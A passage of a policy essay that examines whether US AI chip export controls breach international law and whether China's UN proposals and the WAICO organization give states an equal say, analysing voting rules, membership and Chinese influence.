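China remains free to build AI and is doing so. In the week WAICO was founded, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes as the largest open model so far. The controls make such work slower and more expensive, but China's liberty to develop AI does not by itself oblige anyone to sell it chips. To show a breach, China needs a claim, which could come from three sources.

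China can look first to the rule against intervention, which in the 1970 Declaration also covers economic coercion. But in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervention, because a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it. An embargo on all trade is much harsher than a limit on one kind of chip. The chip controls also don't fit the idea of coercion well, since the United States wants China to have less computing power and is not offering to lift the controls in return for a change in Chinese policy.

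Trade law is more promising, because members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) do have claims against one another. The WTO's main agreement on goods prohibits most export restrictions other than taxes and requires a member to treat exports to all other members alike. Rules that sort countries into groups appear to breach both requirements. China started a WTO dispute over the chip controls in December 2022. The United States relies on an exception for essential security interests and maintains that each state judges for itself when the exception applies, but WTO panels have held since 2019 that they can review its use. However, a losing government can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. China may therefore have a decent claim but no way to enforce it. It also uses security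 grounds to defend its own licensing of rare earth exports, so it might not welcome a very strict ruling on the exception.

The closest text to China's argument is the Declaration on the Right to Development, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1986 by 146 votes to one, with eight abstentions and the United States voting against. Under Article 3, states have a duty to cooperate in "eliminating obstacles to development", and should promote an economic order based on, among other things, sovereign equality. If AI is as important to development as the Tsinghua scholars believe, withholding chips could well count as an obstacle. But the Declaration is not a treaty, and it does not mention specific technologies. It also gives the right to development to individuals and peoples, while states are mostly responsible for putting it into effect. The Declaration seems to help a poor country seeking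 computing power for its hospitals more than China in a contest for the most advanced models.

The United States argues that AI chips serve armies and intelligence services as well as companies, and that a government need not equip a rival. Most governments accept some version of this argument. In its own 2025 action plan, China asks only for the free flow of "non-sensitive" technology. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also justifies its policy by "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", which is broader than keeping weapons from an adversary and close to what China means by hegemony. The January rule weakens the security case further, because it allows chips to be sold to China in half the American quantity, which presumably means they are not very dangerous. Still, no general rule of international law forbids a state from trying to keep a technological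 lead.

Malaysia may have a stronger complaint than China. The November rule covers transfers of chips within a foreign country, so the United States can require a license for a deal between two Malaysian companies in Malaysia. The EU AI Act, by contrast, mostly depends on a connection to the EU's own market. Western Europe objected to this kind of reach in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community protested that this violated international law, and President Reagan lifted the measures within months. Some members of Congress now want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Pressing allies to change their own export policies would come closer to intervention than refusing to sell to China does.

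## Does China's alternative give every state an equal say?

China supports two alternatives to the Western-led frameworks: the UN, which it calls the main channel for AI governance, and WAICO, which it set up. Neither weights votes by a member's size or wealth. They differ in how much there is to vote on and how much the other members depend on China.

### The UN as the main channel

In 2024 China and the United States still supported each other's proposals on AI at the UN. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the General Assembly adopted in March, and the United States co-sponsored China's resolution on capacity-building in July. Besides aid, China's resolution calls for a non-discriminatory business environment for AI. This is probably as close as China could get to complaining about export controls in a text the United States would support.

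In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the two bodies that China had backed in its action plan a month earlier. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any country. They serve in a personal capacity and summarize research without recommending policy. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting open to every UN member.

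The agreement ended in February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's membership. China and most American allies voted in favor, and the list passed by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, although the list included two Americans. The American delegate objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. China's vote fits its argument well, but China risked little by voting in favor because the panel cannot oblige it to do anything.

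The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments take part on equal terms but do not vote on rules. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, thinks the UN's current work on AI cannot lead to binding regulation, and notes that states are not discussing a treaty. Nauru therefore has the same say as China over AI rules at the UN, but so far there have been no binding rules to decide.

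### What the WAICO agreement provides

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that WAICO is independent of the UN, but that its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026). China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organization in July 2025, and 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai a year later. The state news agency, Xinhua, reported in Chinese that WAICO's members would uphold "sovereign equality" (主权平等), the phrase missing from the 2023 Initiative.

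According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis of the agreement, any state may apply to join WAICO, with no conditions about its political system, laws or human rights record. The Council, in which all members meet, approves applications. These rules are more open than those of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, under which a single party can block an outsider from joining. WAICO's only other main organ is a Secretariat, though the Council can create subsidiary bodies.

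The Council tries to decide by consensus. If it cannot reach one "after every effort has been exhausted", two thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. At least two thirds of all members must attend. With 29 members the quorum is therefore 20, and if only those 20 come and all of them vote, a proposal needs 14 votes. (Magliveras gives the figure as 13, but that is just under two thirds of 20.)

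| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

China has no veto under this rule. If WAICO had 38 members and all of them voted, 26 could adopt a decision against China's wishes, and China would need twelve allies to block one. Dominica, with fewer than 70,000 people, would have the same voting power as China, which has roughly 20,000 times as many. A member can hold up a decision alone only until someone decides that the members have exhausted every effort at consensus, so much will depend on who makes that decision.

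Magliveras is worried that the agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Suppose the first three members were China, Russia and Laos. Two of them would make a quorum, and Magliveras warns that one vote could then carry a decision. One vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained and the Council followed the usual practice of not counting abstentions as votes. If only China and Laos voted, they would have to agree, since one vote out of two is only half. If all three voted, Russia and Laos could outvote China.

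Even a Council this small could adopt the rules of procedure and the scale of contributions. States that ratified later would inherit these decisions, much as countries that became independent after 1945 inherited the UN Charter. They would need 26 of 38 votes to change what two governments had decided.

### Signatories and members

Signing the WAICO agreement does not make a state a member. A state normally has to ratify the agreement before it can vote or must pay contributions. The Chinese government nevertheless calls all the signatories founding members, and others have followed its usage.

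Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 38 signatories. China was the first to ratify the agreement, which its legislature approved on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti, a Russian state news site. Treaties usually treat acceptance as equivalent to ratification. WAICO therefore seems to need one more ratification before it legally exists, although Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) announced its creation in July.

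The signatories include many states that the Western-led frameworks left out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37. (SESEC is a project that European standards bodies run to follow standardization in China.) About 28 of them, including Pakistan, Ethiopia and Vietnam, appear to have belonged to none of the seven initiatives that the UN advisory body counted in 2024. But some 90 of the 118 states outside all seven initiatives had not signed WAICO's agreement, and the 37 do not include India, Nigeria or any member of the G7.

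SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 have nearly half the world's population. Based on national population figures, the share seems closer to 40 percent, and more than two fifths of those people live in China.

### What the votes can decide

According to Magliveras, WAICO's functions cover only civilian AI. The organization is to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help members train people and do research, and "align and coordinate" their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks it could issue binding principles without a new treaty, though WAICO has announced no such plan. Xinhua's article in Chinese reported that membership would not place "unnecessary" restrictions on a country's AI development, which does not rule out necessary ones.

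How much an equal vote is worth depends on the organization's powers. *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, argues that sovereign equality in WAICO's plenary would give states in the Global South leverage and keep advanced countries from dominating. The argument is sensible, but the post describes a stronger WAICO, with binding safety standards, compliance monitoring and a fund for transferring technology. If the real organization only recommends standards and arranges training, a majority of small states can outvote China, but China may ignore the resulting recommendation.

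The votes could have more force because the Council sets each member's annual contribution. It uses the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. Countries in the union's highest class pay fifty times as much as those in the lowest ordinary class, and the least developed countries pay even less. WAICO may also consider a member's level of development. China will therefore probably pay far more than Lesotho for the same single vote, whereas in the International Monetary Fund a larger quota brings more votes.

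WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and can earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort the organization's purposes. These safeguards are reasonable, but they do not remove a generous donor's influence. If a Chinese company offers to pay for a training center in Maputo, the other members can vote to reject the offer, but they cannot secure a replacement donor by voting.

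### China's weight in the organization

Magliveras describes WAICO as "devised and so far executed by one state, China". Its headquarters will be in Shanghai, so Chinese candidates will find it easiest to take jobs in the Secretariat, and delegates from Kenya or Brazil will need Chinese visas. Hosting the UN gives the United States similar control over entry. In 1988, the General Assembly moved a debate from New York to Geneva because the United States had refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. WAICO's Council has to respect "equitable geographical distribution" in choosing its chairperson, so the post should not always go to China.

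Technology is the larger source of Chinese influence. Xinhua puts China's core AI industries at 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, with more than 6,200 companies. SESEC notes that most of the other signatories have limited AI capabilities. China will therefore be the main supplier for most purposes in a scheme to match supply with demand, and the others will mostly be customers. They could outvote China on a technical standard, but they could not make a Chinese company build a model that meets the standard or offer that model cheaply.

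China has also restricted its own exports. In 2020 it began requiring companies to get a license to export recommendation algorithms like TikTok's. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to ship certain goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, including between two other countries. It planned to review case by case any exports meant for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. China suspended the October rules a month later as part of a truce with the United States. It has also reportedly considered restricting exports of its most advanced AI models.

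If it did, WAICO's poorer members might be in the position of the governments that lost access to Anthropic's models in June. They would be somewhat better protected where they use open models, because a ministry that has downloaded a model to its own servers can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, though it wouldn't get newer versions. Equal votes in WAICO would give members no obvious remedy, since Chinese law governs China's export licensing.

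### Governments and the people they govern

Some human rights advocates, including Michael Caster and Yaqiu Wang, object that equality among governments can leave out the rights of the people they rule. In Xinjiang, police have used software that combines surveillance data to pick out Uyghurs for investigation and detention. The government responsible for that policing also represents the Uyghurs in WAICO. The principle of non-interference in domestic affairs, which is part of China's doctrine of cyber sovereignty, makes it harder for anyone else to raise the Uyghurs' case.

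WAICO's design does little to meet this objection. SESEC reports that the Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers, which would leave out human rights groups. The post on Völkerrechtsblog proposes an advisory council modelled on the International Labour Organization, where each country sends two delegates from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers, and each delegate votes separately. The signed agreement may allow the Council to create a similar subsidiary body, but doesn't require it to.

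China's defenders can answer that the UN works in much the same way, and that keeping a repressive government out of a meeting does not give its citizens a voice there. People in poor countries also have interests that their governments can advance. A patient in Zambia may care more about whether the local clinic gets a diagnostic system than about who drafted the rules for it. This is a good point about access to AI, but it does not show that the patient will be safe from misuse of the data the system collects. The Council of Europe's treaty would at least oblige its parties to protect human rights where they use AI. Magliveras's account of WAICO's purposes mentions human-centric, ethical and trustworthy AI, but not human rights.

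### China's own privilege

China asks for equality in decision-making but keeps its veto in the Security Council, which looks inconsistent. China can reply that it could not abolish the veto alone, since amending the Charter requires ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all of the Council's five permanent members. It has also not asked for a veto in WAICO, and the Security Council has made no general rules on AI.

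The reply is fair where AI is concerned, but China could limit its own use of the veto without amending the UN Charter. More than a hundred states support a French and Mexican proposal that the permanent members refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and China has not joined them. China seems to want equality in new institutions while keeping its veto in the Security Council, as most permanent members probably would.

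### Whose standards spread

Magliveras notes that Basu, writing in May 2026 for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggested that China would use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions. He thinks this is plausible. WAICO could take part in the Global Dialogue as an organization, alongside its individual members, and if the UN ever drafted a legal instrument on AI, any rules WAICO had already agreed would be an obvious starting point. Its 38 signatories make up about a fifth of the General Assembly. They would not have to vote together, but China would have had years to build agreement among them.

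Standards can also spread without a vote. Imagine that Tanzania's government trains its officials on a Chinese course, rents computing power from a Chinese company and buys a Chinese system for its tax office. When it later writes technical standards, the cheapest option will be to adopt those its equipment already meets. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO's openness will produce "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards", and compares WAICO to the Belt and Road. European standards bodies have their own interest in this question because they compete with Chinese ones. EU rules spread in a similar way through the Brussels effect, but the other states they reach don't have even a formal vote.

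WAICO's members would have some protection, because they could vote down a standard or leave the organization on a year's notice. Magliveras thinks some might leave if few states ratify. Although leaving would be legally easy, it would be harder in practice for a country that had built its public services on Chinese systems.

### Why governments sign anyway

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke in Shanghai the next day. According to Xinhua, he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and argued that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI, saying, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." This is valuable support for China, though Guterres did not say that every state should have equal power or that the forum should be in Shanghai.

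For many governments, the practical offer probably matters more than the principle. WAICO's stated priority is to help developing countries get AI technology, services and training. A country that cannot afford to develop its own models has good reason to accept this help rather than wait for a binding UN agreement that nobody is negotiating. The United States has made the offer more attractive. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia had all signed the WAICO agreement by the time the new American licensing rule for advanced chips began to apply to them in November.

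Few of the signatories have chosen China exclusively. Brazil also adheres to the OECD's AI Principles, and Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The article *Kazakhstan Joins Global AI Partnership to Advance Trusted International Cooperation* (Raimbekova, 2026) reported that Kazakhstan had joined another AI grouping. Three weeks later, the country's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference. Xinhua's Chinese-language article presented this freedom as part of WAICO's design, since membership does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties.

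Working with several powers may do more for these states than an equal vote in any one organization. If Brazil dislikes a Chinese standard, it can buy from an American or European company, and China knows this when it bargains. Laos and Sudan have fewer alternatives, so they will find it harder to vote against China in the Council, even though their votes count the same as Brazil's.
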